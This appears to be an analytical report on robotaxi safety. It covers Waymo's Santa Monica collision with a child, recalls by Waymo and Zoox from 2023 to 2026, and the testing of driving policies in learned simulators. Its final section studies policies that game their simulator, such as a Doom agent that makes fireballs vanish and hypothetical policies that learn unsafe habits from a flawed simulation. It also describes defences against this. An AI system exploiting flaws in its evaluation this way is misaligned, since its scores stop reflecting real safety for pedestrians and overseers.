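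Koopman's main objection is that the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the risks in view, and that a child stepping out between vehicles is an ordinary event at school drop-off. Such a driver might have been going more slowly before the girl appeared, which NIEON cannot represent. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), safety experts similarly said that context, judgement and experience matter as well as quick reactions.

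Waymo's results from Chandler support his general point. Of the 36 collisions that a driver responding to someone else's mistake could have avoided, ordinary careful driving prevented 20 before any emergency arose, and emergency braking and swerving prevented another 12.

The benefit of a slower approach in Santa Monica can be estimated. At constant braking *a* over a distance *d*, a car's initial speed *v*₀ and final speed *v*₁ satisfy

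$$v_0^2 - v_1^2 = 2ad$$

The car went from 17 to 6 mph before it reached the girl. With the same braking over the same distance, the highest initial speed from which it would have stopped is

$$v_0 = \sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

A car travelling just over 1 mph slower would have stopped in time, and at 15 mph it would have stopped about a foot short of the girl. These estimates assume that she came into view when the car was the same distance away, that the car began braking at the same point and that she stayed where it hit her. They also treat Waymo's rounded speeds as exact and ignore the time that brakes take to build up. Including that build-up, with NIEON's values, raises the highest speed from which the car could have stopped in time only to about 16 mph. A slower car would also travel less far before its brakes engaged and would give the girl more time to get out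 of the way, so if anything the estimates slightly understate the benefit of a lower speed.

Waymo says a human driver approaching at 17 mph would have hit the girl at 14 mph. If that is right, and the driver needed between half a second and one second to respond after she came into view, then by the same reasoning the driver would have stopped in time from about 13 or 14 mph with the same reaction time and braking. A human who passed the queue 3 or 4 mph slower than the robotaxi could therefore have avoided the collision despite reacting more slowly.

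Waymo has reasonable answers to this. Its car was travelling well below the 25 mph speed limit where the collision happened. William Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. Anyone calculating a safer speed afterwards also knows where the girl was. Slowing to 13 mph for every queue in the city would delay traffic many times for each child protected, but this queue was beside a school during drop-off, and a car spends only a small part of its day in such conditions.

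The car may also have broken a lower speed limit just before the collision. The NTSB puts the impact about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. The published facts do not establish this, because the car had just turned left from a stop sign and was probably still accelerating. If it left the zone at exactly 15 mph, it had about 8 metres to reach 17 mph before it braked. That needs an acceleration of only 0.8 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. The car's log would show whether it exceeded 15 mph inside the zone.

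If the car obeyed the speed limit, it was speeding up as it passed a line of cars outside a school. If it had kept to the limit that applied 40 feet earlier, it would probably have stopped in time. The stricter rule for passing a blind spot, which limits speed according to how fast a hidden person might emerge, could have required it to go even slower.

NHTSA is asking whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. Waymo is probably right that its car reacted faster than a person would have, but that doesn't answer the question. Investigators could get closer to an answer by measuring how fast people drive past the same queue on school mornings. They would still have to decide whether to compare the robotaxi with an average driver or a careful one.

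### A reference driver that can slow down in advance

In June 2026 Waymo introduced ReD ("Reference Driver"), a successor to NIEON that it developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) says ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict, which is what Koopman found missing.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that keeps a set of guesses about where the other vehicle is and what it will do next. The simulation initially gives more weight to guesses in which the other driver follows the rules, and relaxes this assumption if that driver breaks one. Surprise accumulates as events depart from the simulated driver's goals and predictions, and when it reaches a threshold, the simulated driver makes a new plan. In one simulation,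 a car ahead braked suddenly. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake.

The team set the model's parameters by hand so that it matched people's behavior in two situations: a braking car ahead and an oncoming car drifting into the driver's lane. It then tested the model with the same parameters on a third situation, in which a car turns into the driver's path at a junction. When the drifting car came at an intermediate angle, most people in a driving simulator failed to find a way out and crashed. The model reproduced this weakness, crashing in 82.3% of runs. It matched people's steering times less well. When the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

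All three situations began with another vehicle doing something sudden, and none involved a pedestrian or a blocked view. They are therefore weak evidence that ReD can represent a driver who slows down outside a school before anything has happened. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so independent researchers could test ReD in a scenario where a child comes out of a queue of cars. They would need to compare it with real drivers in the same situation, including how fast those drivers were going before the child appeared.

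By early September 2026 the NTSB had not issued a final report on Santa Monica or determined a probable cause. The Tempe investigation took about 20 months, so a similar pace would put the report in the autumn of 2027. If the public docket includes the car's speed through the 15 mph zone and the time of its first detection, outsiders can check most of the calculations above. The agency could also ask Waymo to replay the encounter with the car approaching at 15 mph.

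## What robotaxi recalls from 2024 to 2026 say went wrong

Recall reports are among the best public evidence of how robotaxi software went wrong, because crash reports rarely give a cause. When a manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect, it must send NHTSA a report describing the defect, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. These reports usually appear within months of an incident, well before the NTSB finishes an investigation.

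Recall reports are the company's own account, and often a short one. NHTSA's form has a separate field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses and construction zones, so readers have to work out the cause from a few sentences elsewhere in the form. A robotaxi recall rarely takes cars off the road. Waymo had updated every affected vehicle before it filed its reports on a towed pickup, school buses and police officers directing traffic.

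### A towed pickup and a fallen scooter rider

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo with the same software hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minor, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). The company updated its fleet between 20 December and 12 January, and in February it recalled the earlier software, which had run on 444 vehicles.

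Waymo said its software predicted the wrong path for the pickup because the pickup and the tow truck were pointing in different directions. A vehicle usually travels in the direction it points, but a towed vehicle follows the tow truck. If a pickup sits at 30 degrees to the road while being towed along it at 10 metres per second, and the software predicts that it will travel in the direction it points, the predicted position after one second will be 5 metres too far to one side, which is more than the width of a lane. The software would then treat the lane as clear while the pickup was still in it. To avoid this error, the software has to account for the connection between the two vehicles. Cruise's software had also failed to account for the connection between the two halves of an articulated bus.

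Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued two recalls in May 2025, each covering 270 vehicles, after its software misjudged other road users. In Las Vegas, a car approached from the side of the road and stopped to give way. The robotaxi, which had predicted that the car would keep going, hit it. In San Francisco, a person on an electric scooter ran into a Zoox robotaxi that had just braked at a junction, and fell beside it. The robotaxi then moved off and completed its turn without touching the rider again. Zoox changed the software to keep the vehicle still when someone may be very close to it.

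In the San Francisco incident, the car started moving again after a collision while a person was on the ground next to it. The error was similar to the one in Cruise's crash of October 2023, though the incident was far less serious. By then, Cruise's crash had been the industry's most widely discussed failure for a year and a half, but a recall requires only the company that files it to make changes.

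### An update that sent cars past school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past them while the stop arm was still out.

Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces this to a software release dated 20 August 2025 and features that were already in place. Those features kept robotaxis from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software could determine that a robotaxi waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive it on to clear the road.

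The rule makes sense for a city bus waiting to pull out. Around school buses, it was harmless only as long as the software predicted that a bus with its arm out would stay put. For example, the rule might apply whenever the software estimates at least a 50% chance that a bus is waiting to move. If the old prediction method gave 30% for a bus loading children and the new one gives 60%, the car now drives on, even though the rule is unchanged. The new method could still be more accurate on average across all road users, so a test that measured only that average would show an improvement.

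Cruise's collision with the articulated bus had also followed a new release. Such defects are hard to find by driving around, because the situation that exposes them may be uncommon. If the new software failed in 1% of its encounters with stopped school buses, Waymo would have needed about 300 encounters for a 95% chance of observing a single failure:

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

Most American schools were closed in the weeks before 20 August, so the cars probably encountered few school buses. Waymo might have tested the release on recordings from the previous school year, but the filing does not describe the testing.

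The dates come from the filing and from NHTSA's correspondence, including NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first inquiry, and an email by an agency official, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the August release |
| 22 September | A robotaxi slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it; the first case Waymo knows of |
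| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo receives 12 citations that it links to the defect |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry into an estimated 2,000 vehicles |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an update outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The update reaches all affected vehicles |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
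| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring, and in October its engineers were already investigating a rise in such events. So the company had a working indicator of the kind UL 4600 requires. But the last car didn't get the update until 56 days after the first known case, and the robotaxis kept driving near school buses throughout that time.

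According to the filing, there were no collisions, and the sensors and software for avoiding people remained fully functional while a car passed a bus. This is some reassurance about children in plain view, but much less about a child in front of the bus, who may be hidden. The formula for passing a parked van limits the speed to *a*(*s*/*w* − *t*). If the gap *s* between the bus and the car's path is 3 metres, the child's running speed *w* is 3 metres per second, the reaction time *t* is 0.3 seconds and the braking *a* is 7 metres per second squared, the limit is 4.9 metres per second, or 11 mph. If the gap is only 1.5 metres, the limit falls to about 3 mph. Drivers don't need to make this calculation, because the law requires them to wait.

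### Most of the reported incidents came after the fix

The Austin school district had documented 23 incidents by January 2026, and its spokesperson said they had continued after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy.

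The total number of school bus incidents NHTSA counted is not public (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026), but the recall filing gives a rough minimum. The 12 citations and the uncited case of 22 September all came before the remedy was complete. If NHTSA's count includes those 13 incidents, at least 14 others must have come later, because NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted did.

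That does not prove that the update had no effect. The August release had been on most of the fleet for only about nine weeks when the update was complete, whereas NHTSA could collect later incidents for almost a year. School districts and police were also watching for Waymos by then. The number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus may have fallen even though the total rose. To get the figures needed to check this, NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published the answer.

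Another possibility is that the remedy fixed the defect Waymo described, but cars were also passing buses for other reasons. The remedy made staying put for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way. In the filing, Waymo mentions other improvements around school buses but does not say it corrected the prediction itself. NHTSA's inquiry is also broader than the recall, because it covers any case in which a Waymo passes a school bus that is loading or unloading or has its arm out, whatever the cause.

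The incident that started the inquiry may be an example. NHTSA's letter describes a Waymo that came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus, passed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left around it. The stop arm was on the other side of the bus, so the car may not have seen it clearly until late in the turn. A car that doesn't detect the arm needs a different fix from one that detects it and then decides to get out of the way.

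The early numbers also suggest more than one cause. School officials documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That total is about twice the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect, though some of the other violations may not have led to citations. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of the Austin violations came after Waymo had told the district about a fix, but some of those may have involved cars that were still waiting for it. Delayed updates do not explain NHTSA's later count, which starts when the rollout ended.

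Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. If so, the problem may now be much smaller, but incidents can go uncited, because a citation requires a camera or an officer at the scene and someone who decides to issue it. Waymo's first case did not lead to one. The company's monitoring can find incidents without a citation, so the number of incidents per thousand encounters with school buses, before and after each update, would be much stronger evidence.

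### A wrong answer from remote assistance

A remote agent's error, which the November update could not have fixed, contributed to one of the later incidents. On 12 January 2026, just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo approached a school bus in Austin that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB, it then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

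Here the software sensibly stopped and requested help when it was uncertain. The human agent gave the wrong answer, and the software acted on it. The NTSB has not yet published what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer or what instructions the company had given. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied. Waymo's Safety Board had considered how often people do this when it decided on the recall in December. Comparing the cars with human drivers is a fair way to measure risk, but a company can correct its procedure for every car at once, which nobody can do for human drivers.

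Whether the car should drive on after a "No" depends on how sure it was beforehand. If the software gives a probability *p* that the signals are active, and the agent answers wrongly with probability *e* in either case, then after a "No" the probability that they are active is

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{"No"}) = \frac{p\,e}{p\,e + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

With *p* = 0.9 and an agent who is wrong only 2% of the time, the result is about 16%. That is far too high for driving past children when the alternative is waiting perhaps half a minute. A second agent who also said "No" would bring it down to 0.4%, but only if their mistakes were independent. Two agents looking at the same dark or blurred picture might well make the same mistake.

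A company could instead let remote staff make the car more cautious but not less. If the software estimated a substantial chance that a stop arm was active, the car would wait even if the remote agent said to proceed. The drawback is that when the software was wrong, the car would hold up traffic until the bus left. In its December letter, less than six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had asked what criteria the software and remote assistance used to decide that a car could proceed.

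The question will matter more because companies are giving remote staff more to do. For example, Waymo's June 2026 remedy for construction zones includes using remote assistance more when a car has driven into one.

### The officer behind the traffic

On 8 May 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo robotaxi to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the robotaxi moved off and collided with a car that emerged from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes the filing for recall 26E087, covering 4,488 vehicles. AutoSpies is a car-enthusiast site, but *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, also reports that the view of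 the officer was temporarily blocked.

A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA in May probably describes the same collision, although the exact day is blacked out. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026), a robotaxi in Austin stopped at a junction where officers were directing traffic and "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection". Going 8 mph, it collided with a car that an officer had directed to enter from the right. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles needed towing.

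That narrative leaves out that an officer had told the robotaxi to stop and that the car had lost sight of him. Someone who read only the May report could mistake the crash for an ordinary misunderstanding about who should go first. The report does record that the car was inside its operational design domain, so Waymo had designed the system to handle police officers directing traffic.

Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, about six months after the crash. AutoSpies reports that Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control. Those discussions partly explain why the recall came so late, but not why Waymo took four months to begin the updates.

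### What a system has to remember about someone it cannot see

A tracker that deletes an object after a fixed time, such as Autoware's default of one second, would soon lose an officer behind a passing lorry. But keeping the officer's track for longer would solve only part of the problem, because the system needs to remember several things about him, and they change in different ways:

| What the system remembers | While the officer is hidden | What should change it |
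|---|---|---|
| That he is there | Stays about as likely as before | A clear view of the place with nobody in it |
| Where he is | Becomes less certain each second | A new detection |
| That he is a police officer | Stays the same | Evidence that the classification was wrong |
| That he told the car to stop | Stays the same | A signal to go, or the officers' departure |

For the first of these, the system has to distinguish between failing to detect a person and having no view of the place where the person should be. Let *r* be the probability that the officer is there, and *p* the probability that the sensors would detect him if he were. After one look that detects nobody, the probability becomes

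$$r' = \frac{r(1-p)}{1 - r\,p}$$

If a lorry blocks the view completely, *p* is zero and *r*′ equals *r*, so looking adds no information. If the view is clear and *p* is 0.9, an *r* of 95% falls to 66% after one empty look, 16% after two and 2% after three. In practice it falls more slowly, because successive images are similar and a detector that misses someone once may well miss them again. A fixed timer ignores whether the view was blocked or clear, so it keeps a person who has plainly left for as long as one who is standing behind a lorry.

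At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, the officer could be anywhere within 6 metres of his last detected position after four seconds. His order to stop is still valid, and a human driver who lost sight of him behind a lorry would keep waiting.

It isn't clear which kind of memory failed in Austin. AutoSpies interprets the incident as the car forgetting the officer's order. The software may have deleted the officer's track and the order with it, or it may have kept both but given priority to the clear junction. Keeping tracks longer would help only in the first case.

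An officer who stops one stream of traffic is probably letting another through, and drivers in that other stream may enter the junction without looking. A junction that appears empty is therefore a poor reason to move. The car that the robotaxi hit was moving because an officer had waved it on, and the obstruction kept the robotaxi from detecting it until late. A system that kept the order to stop in memory could have predicted such a car before any sensor detected it.

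Remembering an order for too long also causes problems. The officer may wave the car on while the lorry is still blocking its view of him, or walk off when the traffic lights start working again. The car would then block the junction, perhaps in front of an ambulance. A reasonable rule would be for the car to stay put until it can see the officer again and then follow his next signal, and to ask remote assistance if he does not reappear. The remote agent could still give a wrong answer, so they would need a view of the whole junction, not just a question about whether the road ahead is clear.

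In this case, as in the school-bus case and Zoox's collision with the scooter rider, the vehicle had already slowed or stopped, and the danger came when it set off again. Cruise's car had also stopped before it dragged the woman. All of these vehicles would pass a test that ends once the car has stopped. A better test would continue until the officer or the bus signalled that the car could go, and would include a lorry that blocks the car's view while it waits.

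### Closed lanes, again and again

Waymo's robotaxis continued to enter freeway construction zones after the company's first remedies. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven more robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

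The remedy was supposed to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide and on 19 November filed a new recall, 26E086, for all 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a software remedy when it filed, and the cars stay off freeways in the meantime.

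The first recall may not have solved the problem partly because it never clearly separated two causes. According to the filing, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. Only the failure to recognise the zone is a world-model fault. If a car recognises the zone but enters it anyway to avoid something else, its planner has the wrong priorities, and better recognition will not fix that. The November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not, so some of the later incidents may have involved software with different weaknesses.

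Other Waymo recalls also involved faulty priorities, which a more accurate detector would have done little to fix. In the school-bus case, the software put avoiding an obstruction ahead of the duty to wait. On flooded roads with higher speed limits, a car could detect water it might not be able to cross and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

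California's ban also followed an incident with a rolling roadblock, in which police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan describes how a Waymo tried to drive past. There is no sign or traffic light for drivers to obey, so the software has to recognise what the police are doing and that they have the authority to do it. Hogan expects Waymo to learn such situations one at a time, "recall by recall". That may work for a situation with a single clear cause, but the construction zones show that a known problem can return after the company believes it has dealt with it.

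### Smoke, fog and glare

Zoox recalled software in July 2026 because smoke could confuse its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*). NHTSA had recently called on companies to improve how automated vehicles respond to emergencies. Smoke is a particular problem in emergencies because it is likely to occur where firefighters are walking in the road.

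NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla's driver assistance handles poor visibility. In October 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Because the feature requires human supervision, NHTSA has to consider the warning to the driver as well as what the cameras detect.

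In both cases the system has to recognise that its sensors are working badly and slow down before it detects anything in the way. Suppose fog limits the view to 40 metres, and a vehicle has a reaction time of 0.8 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It can stop within its view only below about 17.6 metres per second, or 39 mph, by the same formula as for the edge of a blind spot. If it has to hand the task to a driver who needs two more seconds to respond, the limit falls to about 24 mph.

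### Which failures came back

The remedies and what followed them were, by late November 2026:

| Case | Type of failure | Remedy | Did it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Wrong path predicted for a vehicle that another was pulling | Software, complete in January 2024 | No repeat reported |
| Zoox, car giving way, 2025 | Wrong path predicted for a car that stopped | Software | No repeat reported |
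| Zoox, scooter rider, 2025 | Moved off with a person on the ground beside it | Software | No repeat reported |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Wrong intention predicted, then wrong priority; in January 2026, a wrong answer from remote assistance | Software, complete in November 2025 | Yes; most incidents NHTSA identified came afterwards. No citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
| Waymo, construction zones, spring 2026 | Zone not recognised, or given too little weight | Freeway restrictions, then software in June | Yes; 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November |
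| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Entered and kept driving in closed lanes | No freeway driving; software still to come | Too early to tell |
| Waymo, police officer, 2026 | Did not stay stopped once the officer was hidden | Software, complete in November 2026 | Too early to tell |
| Zoox, smoke, 2026 | Software confused by smoke | Software | Too early to tell |
| Tesla driver assistance, from 2024 | Poor detection in glare, fog or dust suspected | Inquiry at the engineering-analysis stage since March 2026 | Not applicable |

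## Training and testing inside simulated worlds, 2018 to 2026

If driving software fails at one in a hundred stopped school buses, testers need about 300 encounters to find the failure reliably, and on real roads each encounter puts a robotaxi near children. A simulator can run all 300 before anyone installs the software in a car, but the result is useful only if the software behaves in the simulator as it would on the road.

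Some kinds of crash are far rarer. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, the United States has about one crash per 535,000 miles driven, and 0.064% of crashes involve a tree. That is about one tree collision per 840 million miles, roughly four times the nearly 200 million driverless miles that Waymo reported in February 2026.

Developers also use simulators for training. A driving policy (the program or neural network that chooses what the vehicle does) tries out manoeuvres, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to favour those that score well. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* adds a third use, generating scenarios missing from the recordings.

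### Recorded people do not react

Simulators differ mainly in where the scene comes from and whether the people in it can respond to the vehicle:

| Kind | Source of the scene | Do other road users react? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | A recorded drive | No | Misleads once the vehicle leaves the recorded path |
| Hand-built | Streets and behaviour that engineers design | If someone programs them to | Contains only what the engineers thought of |
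| Reconstruction | A 3D scene computed from recorded images | Only with a separate traffic program | Blurs or leaves gaps away from the recorded path |
| Learned simulator | A neural network trained on driving video | Depends on the design | Can generate things that would not happen |

Suppose a test car was recorded driving at 12 metres per second, with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. Engineers replay the log with new software, which brakes at 4 metres per second squared for someone at the kerb. The following car repeats its recorded motion, so it stays at 12 metres per second and hits the test car from behind 2.7 seconds after the braking starts. The test therefore reports a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided by braking.

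Replay can also hide danger. A pedestrian who waited for the car to pass in the recording will wait again in the replay, even if the new software slows down and a real person would have started to cross. The same limit applies when investigators replay a crash.

The simplest test, called an open-loop test, does not move the vehicle. Engineers show the policy recorded images and compare its planned path with the one the recorded car took. In a closed-loop test, the policy's choices determine where the vehicle goes and what its sensors receive next. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes a learned simulator, notes that open-loop scores cannot capture errors that build up. A policy that steers one degree too far left at 12 metres per second drifts 21 centimetres every second, but in an open-loop test each new image still shows the view from the middle of the lane.

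Developers can make simulated road users respond to the tested vehicle, as in nuPlan, a benchmark cited in the survey *World Models* (2026). The test results then depend on how realistic those responses are.

### How a learned simulator produces a drive

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), from the chip maker Nvidia, describes a learned simulator in enough detail to follow one cycle:

1. A developer supplies a starting camera image, a written description of the weather and light, and a map with lanes, signs and a box for each road user.
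2. The policy receives the image and plans a path.
3. A separate program moves the vehicle along that path, updates the boxes and draws the lanes and boxes from each camera's position.
4. The network starts from random noise and turns it into the next images, using the drawing, the description and stored information about earlier images.
5. The policy receives the new images, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

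The network produces images in batches. With four cameras, each batch covers 533 milliseconds, and the vehicle cannot change its planned path until the batch ends. At 12 metres per second, it travels 6.4 metres in that time. In Santa Monica, reacting about a quarter of a second sooner made the difference between an impact at 14 mph and one at 6 mph, so half-second steps are too coarse to test that kind of conflict. Nvidia wants to shorten the batches, eventually to single images.

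Nvidia trained the network on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. Software found and tracked the road users in these recordings to produce the boxes, and Nvidia discarded clips where the labels were highly uncertain. This filtering is sensible, but it could also remove the people who are hardest for software to identify. It might have discarded a recording of Elaine Herzberg, whose classification kept changing as she crossed the road in Tempe.

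The network also uses its own output as input, so errors can accumulate. Nvidia measured this with Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real video. A lower distance means a closer match. In 20-second drives with its better training method, the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five.

In this design, the box determines where a pedestrian is. Her path comes from a recording or a traffic program, and the network generates her appearance and limb movements. Lifelike video therefore doesn't show that she would react to the car as a real person would.

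### What the developers have shown

Waymo's simulator is based on Genie 3, a general video-generating model from Google DeepMind, and produces lidar data as well as camera images. Most learned simulators work mainly with images, according to the *World Models* survey, although production vehicles usually combine several sensors. Waymo says its engineers can change a recorded drive to test whether the car could have safely driven more confidently instead of yielding. They can also add rare events, such as an elephant or a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. But Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes.

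The British company Wayve described its simulator in *GAIA-2* (2025). Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that early studies found GAIA-3 tests closely mirrored real driving and cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests fivefold. The claim about mirroring real driving is the one that matters for safety, but it comes from Wayve itself, and the magazine gives no figures for it. Tesla has also presented a learned simulator that generates video for its cars' cameras.

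The Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi runs its own driving software inside a learned simulator, according to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). To compare the simulator with others, the paper reports image and video quality scores on 150 public test scenes. These scores do not measure whether the software brakes at the same moment in the simulator as on the road.

In a more useful check, Nvidia ran four driving policies through 501 scenes in both its reconstruction-based simulator and OmniDreams, and counted collisions and departures from the road. The policies ranked in the same order in both simulators. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for the real world when comparing policies.

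That conclusion is too strong. The comparison was between two simulators, and it counted an incident only if the vehicle was within 4 metres of its recorded path. Nvidia reasonably argues that the reconstruction is close to reality within that distance, but a swerve or an early stop can take a vehicle further away. Four policies would match in order by chance only once in 24 times, but three of the four were the same network with four, two and one cameras, so their order was easy to guess. A correct ranking also doesn't provide the collision rate that a safety case needs. Nvidia has released the code and the trained network, so outsiders can at least repeat the test.

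### A policy that learns the simulator's mistakes

An attacker looks for situations in which a network is wrong, and a training algorithm can find them by accident because it keeps whatever scores well. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early and clear example, using a level of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

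A neural network was first trained on 10,000 rounds of random play in a video game to predict what would happen next and whether the player would die. A much smaller program then learned to play entirely inside those predictions. In early experiments, it found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rounds. It could also move in a way that made fireballs disappear as they formed, but neither trick worked in the real game.

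Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the "temperature", a setting that makes the predictions more random. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations, for programs trained at each setting:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
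| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest setting, the program was almost perfect in the simulator but did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which scored 210. The simulated monsters never fired at this setting, whatever the program did, so it never had to learn to dodge. Its high simulated score came from a missing hazard rather than a trick, but the score looks equally good in both cases. At a setting of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, and the program did better in the game than in training. At 1.30, the simulator was too hard for the program to learn much.

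*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the program as optimising against "the quirks of a neural network". Adding noise made those quirks harder to exploit, but Ha and Schmidhuber knew which setting worked best only because they tested each program 100 times in the real game. A robotaxi company can't choose a setting this way, because the bad versions would fail on public roads.

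Suppose that simulated pedestrians always step back when a car edges towards them. A policy that edges forward will finish its trips faster without hitting anyone, so training will reinforce a habit that endangers real pedestrians who do not step back. Or suppose that unusual objects sometimes dissolve as the car approaches. A policy trained on such scenes could learn not to brake for strange objects. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports visual artefacts and inconsistent motion when developers paste an uncommon object into the starting image, because the map has no box for it. Nvidia trained a separate version of the network to reduce the problem.

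*HelloWorld* (2026) describes how simulator and policy can drift away from reality together. The policy makes decisions from generated images, and the simulator generates the next images from its own earlier ones and the policy's new path. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) likewise warn, in the review of earlier research in *HanoiWorld*, that a policy can exploit a learned model's errors. Both papers describe the risk in driving but do not measure how often it occurs.

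Even a simulator without systematic flaws can make a policy look too good if a company picks the winner from many candidates. Suppose 1,000 versions all fail in 1% of conflicts, and the company tests each on 500 simulated conflicts. The chance that a given version passes them all is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

so about seven versions will have a perfect record, although they are no safer than the rest. The company needs to retest the winner on conflicts that played no part in choosing it.

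Another defence is to train several simulators and penalise manoeuvres on which they disagree. If *r̄* is the average score of a manoeuvre across the simulators, *σ* is the standard deviation of those scores, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, the policy trains on

$$r' = \bar{r} - \lambda\sigma$$

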